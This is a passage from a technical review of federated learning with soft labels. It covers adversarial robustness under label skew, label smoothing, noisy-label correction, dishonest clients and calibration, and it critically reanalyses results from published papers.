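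Averaging can then remove robustness while leaving the prediction correct. Consider an image of a 5 and two clients of equal size. The first client has both 3s and 5s, and its logit for 5 exceeds its logit for 3 by 4. If the absolute gradients of this gap sum to 80, the boundary is about 4/80 = 0.05 away, outside a budget of 8/255 (0.031). The second client has 3s but no 5s, so its gap on the same image is only 0.5. If averaging the weights roughly averages the logits, and the two gradients are the same, the global model has a gap of 2.25 and a boundary 0.028 away. It still recognises the 5, but an attacker can now turn it into a 3. (If the clients' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the loss of robustness is smaller.)

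Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, examined a randomly selected client and found that both natural and robust accuracy were lower on its rarer classes. They conjecture that adversarial training makes the imbalance worse. Adversarial examples take more training to fit than ordinary images, and a client with few images of a class also has few adversarial examples of it.

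Chen and colleagues saw the same thing when they gave every client a well-trained model and had the client train it for one pass over its own data. With GAIRAT, an adversarial training method that gives more weight to easily attacked examples, the clients' predictions shifted heavily towards the classes common in their own data. Accuracy on some rare classes fell to zero.

The effect of skew depends on the adversarial training method. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with FedAvg, skew lowered the natural accuracy of standard adversarial training from 58.0% to 46.8% and its robust accuracy, averaged over four attacks, from 32.0% to 26.8%. TRADES lost less natural accuracy (4 points) but slightly more robust accuracy (6 points).

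### Label smoothing at every client

Dang and colleagues combined federated adversarial training with label smoothing in 2023 and extended the work in December 2025. Each round follows FedAvg, with every client taking part, but local training has four steps:

1. The client runs PGD on its training images, with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
2. It makes more training images by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It also crops and flips images at random.
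3. It smooths the labels of clean, noisy and adversarial images alike, with a smoothing weight of 0.05.
4. It trains on these images and labels for one, three or five passes.

Dang and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the test images, as in their single-model experiments.

They simulated five or ten clients on CIFAR-10. The network was a ResNet-18 with a smaller filter in its first layer and without some of the steps that shrink the image inside the network. These are the main results of Dang and colleagues, after 100 rounds:

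| Each client's data | Clients | Natural | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class mix | 5 | 80.76% | 63.07% | 81% | 71% |
| Same class mix | 10 | 66.23% | 51.51% | 76% | 77% |
| Two classes | 10 | 57.82% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| Two classes, plus shared images | 10 | 85.04% | 63.97% | 72% | 67% |
| One class | 10 | 10.97% | 1.61% | 11% | 11% |
| One class, plus shared images | 10 | 67.42% | 41.18% | 53% | 48% |

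With one class per client, the result of 10.97% is barely better than guessing among ten classes, so smoothing did not overcome the extreme skew. The loss function explains why. Every image on a one-class client has the same smoothed label, so a model can fit that client's data perfectly by outputting that label regardless of the input.

### What the shared images contribute

To reduce the skew, Dang and colleagues borrowed a method from Zhao and colleagues. They set aside 1,000 training images per class and gave each client 500 per class from this pool. With ten clients, each also has about 4,000 private images from the remaining 40,000, so the 5,000 shared images make up more than half of its training data. Every client now has images from all ten classes, so its adversarial training can cover all 45 boundaries between pairs of classes.

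This changes the problem as well as the method, because the clients must now either have a suitable public dataset or be willing to reveal some of their own images.

In the 2025 paper, Dang and colleagues varied the share of the pool that each client received. They used five clients with two classes each and trained for 50 rounds:

| Share of the pool | Natural | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.67% | 24.54% |
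| 10% | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 40% | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 80% | 75.29% | 51.51% |
| 90% | 73.31% | 56.64% |
| 100% | 73.77% | 56.16% |

The first tenth of the pool, 100 images per class, brought most of the improvement. It added 1,000 images to a client's roughly 8,000 private ones, which lengthened local training too little to explain a gain of 26 points under FGSM. With more shared images, robust accuracy rose slowly and unevenly. This is the best-supported finding in the two papers, because the experiment was designed to vary only the amount of shared data. The labels were smoothed throughout, so the experiment can't show the effect of smoothing.

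The experiment with ten clients is harder to interpret. Two-class clients with shared images reached 85.04% natural accuracy, 19 points more than clients that all had the same class mix. Sharing images can at best remove the skew, so that doesn't explain a lead over clients that had none. Part of the gap may come from the amount of local training, since sharing raises the number of images per client in each pass from 5,000 to about 9,000. But five clients with the same class mix had 10,000 images each and reached only 80.76%, and the centralised model, which had the whole training set, reached 78.65%. Some other difference between the runs, or chance, must have contributed.

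The 2025 paper also overstates the effect of skew in one place. It describes a drop in natural accuracy from 66.23% to 26.67% when clients have two classes instead of ten, but the first figure comes from ten clients and 100 rounds, and the second from five clients and 50 rounds. With ten clients and 100 rounds in both cases, accuracy dropped from 66.23% to 57.82%.

Shared data can produce large gains with hard labels too. *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes EFAT, in which each client receives part of a public dataset, makes adversarial examples from it and exchanges them with the other clients. Luo and colleagues trained on four collections of digit images and attacked the resulting model with PGD examples made using a model for a fifth. Depending on which collection was left out of training, EFAT was 5 to 24 points more accurate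 than plain federated adversarial training. They tested only these transferred examples, which are usually weaker than direct attacks, and the clients differed in the style of their images rather than their classes. Even so, a large gain from a method that uses both shared data and soft labels is not evidence that the soft labels help.

### Problems with the robust accuracy figures

The noise that Dang and colleagues add to test images is large compared with the attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, while a PGD perturbation with a budget of 8/255 moves it by at most 1.7. In these tests, DeepFool overshot the decision boundary by a factor of only one millionth, and the Carlini-Wagner attack was set to accept any misclassification, however narrow. Noise of this size can easily carry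 such an image back across the boundary, so accuracies of 70% or 80% under these two attacks are weak evidence of how close the boundary is.

In all ten federated runs for which Dang and colleagues report both attacks, accuracy was higher under PGD than under FGSM, which is a sign of gradient masking. They did not use AutoAttack.

Even more puzzling, the model often classified attacked images more accurately than unmodified ones. With ten clients and the same class mix, it classified 66.23% of unmodified images correctly and 77% of images attacked with PGD. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so a competent attack can't raise accuracy. In four of the ten runs, accuracy under at least one attack exceeded natural accuracy by more than four points. One possible explanation is that the stronger attacks ran on a small sample of test images. Dang and colleagues report accuracy under those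 attacks almost entirely in whole percentages, but natural and FGSM accuracy mostly to two decimal places. A sample of 100 images would give whole percentages and a sampling error of about eight points either way.

Results vary between runs. In the 2025 paper, two centralised runs with what appears to be the same setup had FGSM accuracies of 65.41% and 67.96%. A second pair, with a falling learning rate, had accuracies of 55.95% and 50.67%. The two papers also differ on which learning rate produced which result. The 2023 paper attributes the 65.41% to a falling rate and the 55.95% to a constant one, while the 2025 paper reports the reverse.

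In centralised adversarial training, smoothing gained at most about one point under strong attacks. If single runs of the same setup can differ by 2.5 to 5 points, an effect that small could not be detected here even if there were a hard-label run for comparison. Detecting it would take several runs with soft labels and several with hard labels.

The choice of network may have inflated the robustness figures. Dang and colleagues tried eleven activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied inside the network, and chose ReLU for the federated runs because it gave the best balance of natural accuracy and accuracy under FGSM. With a fixed learning rate, FGSM accuracy was 67.96% with ReLU but only 38.85% with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape. Some of this gap could be real robustness, but FGSM follows the gradient for only a single step, so selecting networks for resistance to it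 also favours those on which that gradient is misleading.

### CalFAT and logit adjustment

CalFAT, the main rival that Dang and colleagues compare their method with, uses logit adjustment and keeps hard labels. During local training, client $i$ adds the logarithm of each class's share of its data to that class's logit before the softmax:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + \log \pi_i^y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + \log \pi_i^k}}$$

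Here $y$ is the labelled class and $\pi_i^k$ is the share of class $k$ on the client, plus a small constant so that missing classes don't produce the logarithm of zero.

Suppose 90% of a client's images are 3s and 10% are 7s. If the network gives an ambiguous image equal logits for the two digits, the adjusted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which match the client's data, so the network does not have to learn that 3s are more common. For a missing class, the term added to the logit is a large negative number, so the adjusted probability and the gradient on that logit are both close to zero. The global model predicts without the adjustment.

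Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the adjustment. With ordinary cross-entropy, clients estimate the probability of each class given the image. Under label skew this probability differs between clients, so their models stay different however much data they have. With the adjustment, all clients estimate the same thing, and their models converge to one another if images of a given class have the same distribution on every client. Adversarial examples may not satisfy this assumption, because each client makes them against its own model, so two clients' perturbed 3s may differ even if their original 3s do not.

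Chen and colleagues tested CalFAT on CIFAR-10 with severe skew ($\beta = 0.1$). They repeated each experiment five times, and the standard deviations were below 0.2 points:

| Method | Natural | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.96% | 28.70% | 26.74% | 22.47% |
| TRADES | 46.06% | 27.75% | 26.31% | 21.70% |
| Zizzo and colleagues' method | 53.35% | 29.14% | 26.27% | 21.89% |
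| CalFAT | 64.69% | 35.03% | 31.12% | 22.91% |

CalFAT raised natural accuracy by almost 18 points over standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by 4.4 points under PGD but only 0.4 under AutoAttack, so most of the benefit was on unmodified images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, CalFAT reached 84.2% natural accuracy, compared with 58.4% for the next best method, but led by less than one point under AutoAttack.

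Dang and colleagues report that their method beats CalFAT on the same kind of split, with five clients and 150 rounds. They give CalFAT 64.69% natural accuracy and 35.02% under FGSM. These figures are within 0.01 points of the published ones, so they were probably copied rather than measured in a new run. For their own method they give 68.52% natural accuracy and two different figures under FGSM, 50.17% in the text and 54.66% in the table. The text's figure is more likely to be right, because it matches the 43.3% relative improvement they report, and 54.66% is also their result for a different run with milder skew.

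The lead is at least 15 points with either figure, but Chen and colleagues' clients had no shared images and CalFAT's test images had no added noise. In earlier results, sharing a tenth of the pool gave a gain of 26 points under FGSM, and adding noise to the training and test images gave a gain of 18 in a centralised model. Either difference could account for the whole lead, and without AutoAttack results for Dang and colleagues' method, it is unclear whether any of the lead would remain under a stronger attack.

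### The global model's predictions as targets

Zhang and colleagues use soft targets from the global model in a method called decision boundary based federated adversarial training (DBFAT). They reason that the averaged model has a better decision boundary for natural images than any client's own model, so a client that stays close to its predictions should lose less natural accuracy during adversarial training. For an image $x$, its adversarial version $x'$ and its hard label $y$, the client minimises

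$$v\,H\big(y, p(x')\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p^g(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the client's model, $p^g$ is the global model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the soft target. The client therefore has to give the attacked image the right class, and also a distribution similar to the one the global model gives the original image.

The factor $v$ gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. The client counts the PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify each image, divides that count by the total for the batch and subtracts the result from 1. If four images need 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, their weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

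Zhang and colleagues removed each part in turn, which makes this the most direct test of a soft target in federated adversarial training. Robust accuracy is an average over FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and MIM, an iterative attack with momentum:

| Version | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 robust | Fashion-MNIST natural | Fashion-MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DBFAT | 52.16% | 27.80% | 75.89% | 59.63% |
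| Without the soft target | 51.04% | 26.84% | 73.96% | 58.23% |
| Without the image weights | 48.44% | 25.89% | 72.35% | 56.34% |

On CIFAR-10, the soft target raised natural accuracy by 1.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.0 point. On Fashion-MNIST, the gains were 1.9 and 1.4 points. These gains are in the expected direction but small, and the attacks used to measure robust accuracy were all weaker than AutoAttack.

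There are also reasons to doubt differences of this size. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison also tests full DBFAT on skewed CIFAR-10. Its natural accuracy there (52.24%) is almost the same as in the ablation, but its average accuracy under the same four attacks is 25.1%, which is 2.7 points lower. The effect of the image weights is also odd. In a batch of 128 images that need between 1 and 20 steps, with an average of 10, the weights would range only from 0.984 to 0.999. It is hard to see how removing them could lower natural accuracy by 3.7 points, unless the batches were very small or the runs varied a lot.

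A stronger soft target can reduce robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 4 increased natural accuracy from 75.6% to 81.7% but reduced robust accuracy from 47.8% to 37.4%. On MNIST, robust accuracy peaked at 53.2% with $\lambda = 1.5$ and fell to 26.6% at 4, while natural accuracy hardly changed. A client that follows the global model's predictions too closely may not optimize the hard-label term enough, and that term is meant to provide robustness.

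### Other soft targets in federated tests

TRADES, which uses the model's own prediction as its soft target, beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack in a centralised model but was 0.8 points worse in Chen and colleagues' federated experiment. Chen and colleagues also tested both methods with their logit adjustment, which removes much of the bias that skew gives a client's predictions towards its common classes. That bias might have hidden a benefit of TRADES, but with the adjustment TRADES was still slightly worse, reaching 63.1% natural accuracy and 30.3% under PGD, compared with 63.9% and 30.7% for standard adversarial training.

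Zhang and colleagues found a much larger difference in the other direction. On their skewed CIFAR-10 split, TRADES had 17.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 8.6% for standard adversarial training. However, the standard method had almost failed to train, with a natural accuracy of 15.3%. When all clients had the same class mix, TRADES was 1.2 points worse than the standard method under AutoAttack.

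They also tested adversarial vertex mixup (AVMixup), which combines soft labels with mixed inputs. It extends the adversarial perturbation beyond the usual budget, picks a random point between the original image and this more distant one, and gives points further from the original a softer label. The table compares it with standard adversarial training on hard labels:

| Data | Hard labels, natural | AVMixup, natural | Hard labels, AutoAttack | AVMixup, AutoAttack |
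|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same class mix | 98.5% | 98.6% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| MNIST, skewed | 97.8% | 97.5% | 43.8% | 41.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, same class mix | 76.1% | 79.3% | 60.9% | 50.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, skewed | 72.9% | 72.1% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10, same class mix | 58.8% | 70.3% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 15.3% | 48.2% | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, skewed | 39.3% | 46.6% | 14.4% | 19.5% |

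AVMixup was less robust than hard-label training on both simple datasets, by more than 10 points when clients had the same class mix. On CIFAR-10 with the same class mix, it raised natural accuracy by 11.5 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Its clear gains under AutoAttack came on colour photographs when the class mix differed across clients, and the largest was again over the baseline that had nearly failed to train. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing, because hard-label training worked reasonably well there and AVMixup still gained 5 points. But AVMixup also changes the training images, so it is unclear how much of that gain, if any, comes from the softer labels.

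## Wrong labels and dishonest clients

Wrong labels and dishonest clients can both damage training, even if nobody attacks the finished model. Soft labels limit how confidently a model learns a wrong label, but they correct the error only if they contain better information about the true class. Exchanging predictions instead of network weights can help against dishonest clients because predictions, unlike weights, are bounded. Softening the labels that honest clients train on does not provide this protection.

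### How a wrong label pulls

Suppose a client has a photograph of a cat labeled "dog", and its model gives "dog" a probability of 0.01. With the hard label, the gradient on the logit for "dog" is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. With ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the target for "dog" is 0.91 and the gradient is 0.01 − 0.91 = −0.90, so smoothing barely weakens the effect of the wrong label at first. The smoothed label's gradient reaches zero when the probability of "dog" reaches 0.91, while the hard label's gradient keeps pushing that probability toward 1. The smoothed target still makes "dog" the most probable class, and it gives "cat" the same probability as "truck".

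A network can usually fit such a label only by memorising the image, and smoothing seems to reduce this. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, replaced 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-100 with random ones. They then checked what a ResNet-32 predicted for its own training images:

| Smoothing weight | Correctly labelled images: true class | Mislabelled images: true class | Mislabelled images: wrong given class |
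|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% | 8.3% |

With more smoothing, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and recognised the true class of more mislabelled images. Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, because smoothing acts much like a penalty on large weights. But the gain on new images can be small. On ImageNet with the same share of random labels, a smoothing weight of 0.2 raised test accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%, and a weight of 0.6 lowered it to 70.6%.

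They also found that smoothing a teacher's labels improves its students when the labels are noisy, whereas Müller and colleagues had found that it can harm students when the labels are clean.

### Smoothing and loss correction

Loss correction uses knowledge of how labels go wrong to cancel the errors on average. The simplest case is symmetric noise, in which a share $\rho$ of labels change to another class, with all other classes equally likely. With ten classes and $\rho = 0.18$, the average label of a cat image is 0.82 for "cat" and 0.02 for each other class. Smoothing the correct label with a weight of 0.2 gives the same numbers. Smoothing therefore has the same average effect as adding symmetric noise, and smoothing labels that are already noisy moves the average target further from the truth. In this example, smoothing the noisy labels with a weight of 0.1 would lower the average target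 for "cat" from 0.82 to 0.748.

Backward correction, one of the methods that Lukasik and colleagues compare with smoothing, moves the target in the opposite direction from smoothing. In this example it puts 1.225 on the given class and −0.025 on each other class. The average target is then 0.82 × 1.225 − 0.18 × 0.025 = 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, as with correct labels.

These numbers are what the smoothing formula gives for a weight of −0.25. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, proved that loss correction for symmetric noise is label smoothing with a negative weight. If $\alpha_0$ is the best smoothing weight for clean data, the best weight for noisy data is

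$$\alpha = \frac{(K-1)\,\alpha_0 - K\rho}{(K-1) - K\rho}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha_0 = 0.1$, the best weight falls to zero when 9% of the labels are wrong, to −0.16 at 20% and to −1.7 at 60%.

This theory concerns average targets, so it leaves out memorisation, which positive smoothing may reduce. In experiments by Wei and colleagues with symmetric noise, positive smoothing usually helped, but negative smoothing helped more when many labels were wrong:

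| Dataset and wrong labels | Hard labels | Best positive weight | Best negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.0% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

The table reports the best of several smoothing weights, so the comparison favours both kinds of smoothing over hard labels. Training with negative smoothing is also harder. If a class has a target of −0.025, the gradient on its logit stays positive even when its probability is zero, so training keeps pushing the logit down. Wei and colleagues recommend training on hard labels first, then switching to negative smoothing.

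### Noise that differs between classes or clients

A single smoothing weight can cancel symmetric noise, but people tend to confuse classes that look alike. Suppose annotators label 36% of cats as dogs and make the same kind of mistake in four other classes, but always label the remaining five classes correctly, including dogs. If the classes are equally common, 18% of all labels are wrong, as before, so a smoothing weight of −0.25 might seem right. It gives these average targets:

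| Image | Average given label | After correction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.64 cat, 0.36 dog | 0.775 cat, 0.425 dog, −0.025 each other class | 1 cat |
| Dog | 1 dog | 1.225 dog, −0.025 each other class | 1 dog |

The correction leaves a large target for "dog" on cat images and overcorrects the dog images. Wei and colleagues derived a similar result for two classes, where the model becomes overconfident on the class with fewer wrong labels and underconfident on the other.

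If more than half of the cats were labeled "dog", smoothing with any weight below 1 would still leave "dog" with the highest average target for cats. Under symmetric noise with ten classes, by contrast, the true class keeps the highest average target until 90% of labels are wrong. Correcting class-dependent noise requires an estimate of how often each class is mislabeled as each other class.

Noise rates can also differ between clients. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, one with no wrong labels and the other with 36% wrong labels from symmetric noise. The first needs a smoothing weight of 0 and the second −0.67. With −0.25 for both, the average target for the true class is 1.225 on the first client and 0.775 on the second, instead of 1. These errors would cancel in a single gradient step on the pooled data, but client drift can prevent this in FedAvg.

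### Replacing given labels with predictions

When a label is wrong, a model's prediction can still give the true class more probability than the labeled class, which uniform smoothing cannot do. In *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy and Heterogeneous Clients*, Fang and Ye (2022) argue that predictions are to some extent more reliable than noisy labels. Their clients train on a loss that uses both the given label and the model's prediction as targets.

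Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*, present a more recent method, MaskedOptim, which learns a soft label for each suspect example:

1. All clients train on their given labels for 30 rounds, with a logit adjustment for label skew.
2. Each client reports the global model's average loss on each of its classes. The server uses these losses to divide the clients into a cleaner and a noisier group.
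3. Cleaner clients continue as before. Noisier clients give every example a label distribution that starts close to the given label, and gradient descent updates it along with the network's weights.
4. One loss term keeps the distribution near the given label. Another rewards confident predictions, but only on the 80% of examples in each batch with the smallest loss, because these are more likely to have correct labels.
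5. The server combines the clients' models with a geometric median, which gives outlying models less influence than an average does.

Jiang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with noise rates rising evenly from zero on the first client to a stated maximum on the last. They used skewed CIFAR-10 data ($\beta = 0.5$) and CIFAR-10-N, which has the same images with human labels, about 40% of them wrong. The table shows recall averaged over the classes, which equals accuracy on a balanced test set. The earlier methods FedNoRo and FedELC also treat noisier clients differently. FedNoRo uses the global model as a teacher, and FedELC corrects labels.

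| Method | Symmetric noise, up to 40% | Symmetric noise, up to 80% | Noise between pairs of classes, up to 40% | Human errors, skewed data | Human errors, same class mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.96% | 45.34% | 64.65% | 73.40% | 87.25% |
| FedLSR | 57.57% | 55.99% | 55.88% | 53.82% | 81.95% |
| FedNoRo | 70.81% | 57.38% | 72.57% | 81.29% | 87.20% |
| FedELC | 71.21% | 59.77% | 73.45% | 81.25% | 87.47% |
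| MaskedOptim | 71.31% | 61.66% | 73.53% | 81.35% | 87.77% |

Much of the gain over FedAvg probably comes from handling class skew. With human labeling errors, MaskedOptim led FedAvg by 8 points on skewed data but by only half a point when every client had the same class mix, although the labels were equally noisy. MaskedOptim, FedELC and FedNoRo all use logit adjustment, which FedAvg lacks. FedLSR gained a lot on Fashion-MNIST with 70% random wrong labels, but here it beat FedAvg only under the heaviest noise.

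MaskedOptim's results on other datasets were mixed. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with about 39% wrong labels, it reached 71.9% accuracy and FedAvg 69.3%. On AGNews, a collection of news texts, it did worse than FedAvg in three of four noise settings. FedProx, which has no correction for wrong labels, beat both in all four.

The ablation does not show how much the soft labels contribute, because no version trains the noisier clients on hard labels with everything else unchanged. Removing the filter on high-loss examples lowered recall from 71.3% to 70.2%. Replacing the geometric median with ordinary averaging raised recall slightly, to 71.8%. Jiang and colleagues report that the median improves accuracy, but their accuracy figure for the full method is 1.1 points above its recall, although the two should be equal on this test set.

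*FedSIR* (2026) gives hard labels a larger role. Clients with noisier labels first relabel their examples, then train on both the new hard labels and softened predictions from the global model. Relabelling is meant to fix clear mistakes, and the soft predictions reduce overfitting to labels that are still unreliable.

### Models that confirm their own errors

A model trained on wrong labels may learn to predict them, and using its predictions as new labels then reinforces the mistake. A common safeguard is to change labels gradually. For example, *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) mixes the current label with the model's prediction at each correction step.

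Suppose an image has the label "cat", the model gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 every time, and each step mixes the prediction into the label with a weight of 0.3. The label's probability for "dog" rises to 0.27, 0.46 and then 0.59, so the third step changes the most likely class to "dog". This corrects the label if the image shows a dog, but makes it wrong if the image shows a cat. Gradual mixing gives the model time to improve before a label changes, but it does not distinguish wrong labels from wrong predictions.

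Experiments with single models partly support the objection. Wei and colleagues found that Bootstrap, an early method that mixes given labels with the model's own predictions, did worse than ordinary cross-entropy in six of seven noise settings. But early-learning regularisation, which uses a running average of the model's predictions as an extra target, reached 88.9% on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, compared with 75.3% for Bootstrap and 74.0% for cross-entropy. Networks tend to learn clear patterns before they memorise individual labels, so predictions from early in training may be more reliable than later ones, which is also why methods like MaskedOptim use a warm-up period.

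*FedCova* (2026) objects that correction methods still tie the model to possibly wrong labels through their loss functions, and proposes a different loss. MaskedOptim keeps this tie as a safeguard against bad corrections. The choice depends on whether the given labels or the model's predictions are more reliable, which a client can't easily check without some labels known to be correct.

A federated system can also compare clients with one another. In *Dawid-Skene-model-based label-noise mitigation for federated learning* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server runs every client's model on unlabelled public images. It then alternates between estimating the true classes from all the predictions and estimating how often each client's model confuses each pair of classes. Clients with more reliable models get more weight in the average. For example, two clients whose accuracies, averaged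 over classes, are 0.9 and 0.6 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

This method, FedDS, handles noise that varies across classes and clients, and it does not need a clean labelled dataset on the server. Dong and colleagues showed that three methods that do need such a dataset became less accurate as its labels became noisier. However, their model assumes that, given the true class, clients make mistakes independently. If most clients mistake the same cats for dogs, the server may infer that the correct label is "dog". The server may also give too little weight to an honest client whose model fails on classes missing from that client's data.

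### Bounded predictions and dishonest clients

In plain FedAvg, a single dishonest client can move the global model by any amount, because nothing limits the size of the weights it sends. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so if 20 clients send predictions for a shared image and the server averages them, one client can change any class's average probability by at most 0.05.

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) gives this as one of two reasons why federated distillation should resist dishonest clients better than FedAvg. The other is that false predictions affect the server's model only indirectly, through the targets it trains on. The paper proves that the resulting error in the server's gradient is at most proportional to the share of dishonest clients. This does not guarantee a particular accuracy, because the constant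 in the bound depends on the network and the data.

The experiment compared FedAvg with distillation, using 20 clients and CINIC-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs. FedAvg collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise instead of trained weights, while distillation lost only a little accuracy when 45% sent random labels. This is strong evidence that plain FedAvg is fragile, but the comparison exaggerates distillation's advantage because the FedAvg server used none of the available defences, such as median aggregation.

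The protection also weakens when honest clients are unsure. With 45% dishonest clients, 55% of the average comes from honest ones. If the honest clients give the right class a probability of 0.9, its average is at least 0.495. If they give it only 0.6, that minimum falls to 0.33, and a wrong class can overtake the right one.

The protection comes from the predictions being bounded rather than soft, since hard predictions are bounded too. A majority vote may be safer than an average, because an honest client that is only 60% sure still gets a full vote. *Little is Enough* cites the robustness of majority voting as an advantage of FedCT, which exchanges only hard labels.

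Clients can do more damage with designed false predictions than with random labels. Roux and colleagues developed two stronger attacks on distillation, which broke existing defences. Their defence, ExpGuard, evaluates clients by their behaviour over several rounds and improved on methods that evaluate each prediction separately. But they also found a way to make false predictions harder to detect, which made attacks more effective when defences were in place.

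All these tests gave clients the same class mix. Under label skew, an honest client that has never seen a 5 may also send wrong predictions for it, so a defence could wrongly flag it as dishonest. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because skewed data is the main reason to exchange soft labels. Clients in methods such as FedDF send full weights, so they are not limited to bounded predictions.

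### Damage to calibration alone

A dishonest client can damage the global model's confidence without noticeably affecting its accuracy. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026; not the FedNTD group) demonstrated this on three combinations of image dataset and network. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised the global model's ECE from 15.6% to 38.2%, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ECE from 1.6% to 13.5% by making the model over-confident, or to 7.7% by making it under-confident.

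The effect grew with the share of dishonest clients. It was measurable at 10%, and at 40% the average gap between accuracy and confidence had shifted by about 18 to 19 percentage points, while accuracy still changed little. The effect persisted at every level of label skew tested.

A server that monitors only accuracy would miss the attack, and a lower ECE would not rule it out. The CIFAR-100 model was already over-confident, so an attack that reduced its confidence could lower the ECE, in one case to 7.9%. Whether the model is over-confident or under-confident also matters in use. In a simulated health-monitoring system that sent uncertain cases to clinicians, false confidence raised the number of missed critical cases by up to 7.2 times.

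Lee and colleagues tested three ways of making the server's averaging more robust. FoolsGold and MultiKrum reduced accuracy to below about 50% and still did not stop the shift in confidence. FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed on a small trusted dataset, preserved accuracy much better. However, it only partly reduced over-confidence, and the model remained strongly under-confident when the attack pushed it toward under-confidence.

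They also tried correcting the finished model's confidence with up to 500 held-out examples. Ordinary temperature scaling worked best of the four methods but did not reliably restore calibration, and the other three sometimes made it worse. Label smoothing at honest clients would not prevent the attack, because a dishonest client controls its own training and can skip the smoothing.

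## How smoothing at the clients reaches the global model's confidence

Hard labels make many single models over-confident, and smoothing the labels makes them less so. The usual argument for smoothing at the clients is that the global model should therefore be better calibrated too. This conclusion is less certain because averaging the client models also changes confidence, so well-calibrated clients can produce an over-confident or under-confident global model.

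### One model

As training on hard labels widens the logit gaps, a network's confidence approaches 1, while its accuracy on new images may hardly change. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) credits *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) with finding that deep networks are often poorly calibrated, unlike earlier shallow ones, and that temperature scaling is often a very effective correction. Temperature scaling divides a trained model's logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. In 2019, Müller and colleagues showed that label smoothing can improve calibration during training, without held-out data.

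But the smoothed target does not depend on how accurate the model is. If $\pi_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for an image, the smoothed loss is smallest when the model gives that class

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

as Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. Suppose 80% of images that look like a certain blurred photograph are cats. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the best fit to the smoothed labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.73. A model that fits smoothed labels perfectly is therefore under-confident. Smoothing improves calibration in practice because real networks overfit, and the two errors partly cancel.

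Suppose smoothing lowers a model's average confidence by 0.06 and leaves its accuracy at 0.90. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.07 to 0.01 if the model's confidence was 0.97, but grows from 0.01 to 0.05 if it was 0.91, because smoothing then makes the model under-confident.

Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example instructions and answers, made several open models over-confident on a multiple-choice test. Smoothing the labels during this training reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear in a LLaMA3 model with 8 billion weights but much smaller in the versions with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues argue that models with small hidden layers and large vocabularies can't become very over-confident, so smoothing has little to correct.

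*FedLAS* (2026), which is not a federated method despite its name, argues that smoothing addresses only over-confidence, although a model can be over-confident on some training examples and under-confident on others. It uses the size of an example's features to estimate which error applies and adjusts the smoothing accordingly.

### Ranking right predictions above wrong ones

Calibration does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful for selective classification, in which a system accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and rejects the rest. For example, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its network is unsure whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and a diagnostic system should pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Selective classification needs correct predictions to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A model with the same confidence in every prediction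 can be perfectly calibrated, but that confidence is useless for choosing which predictions to reject.

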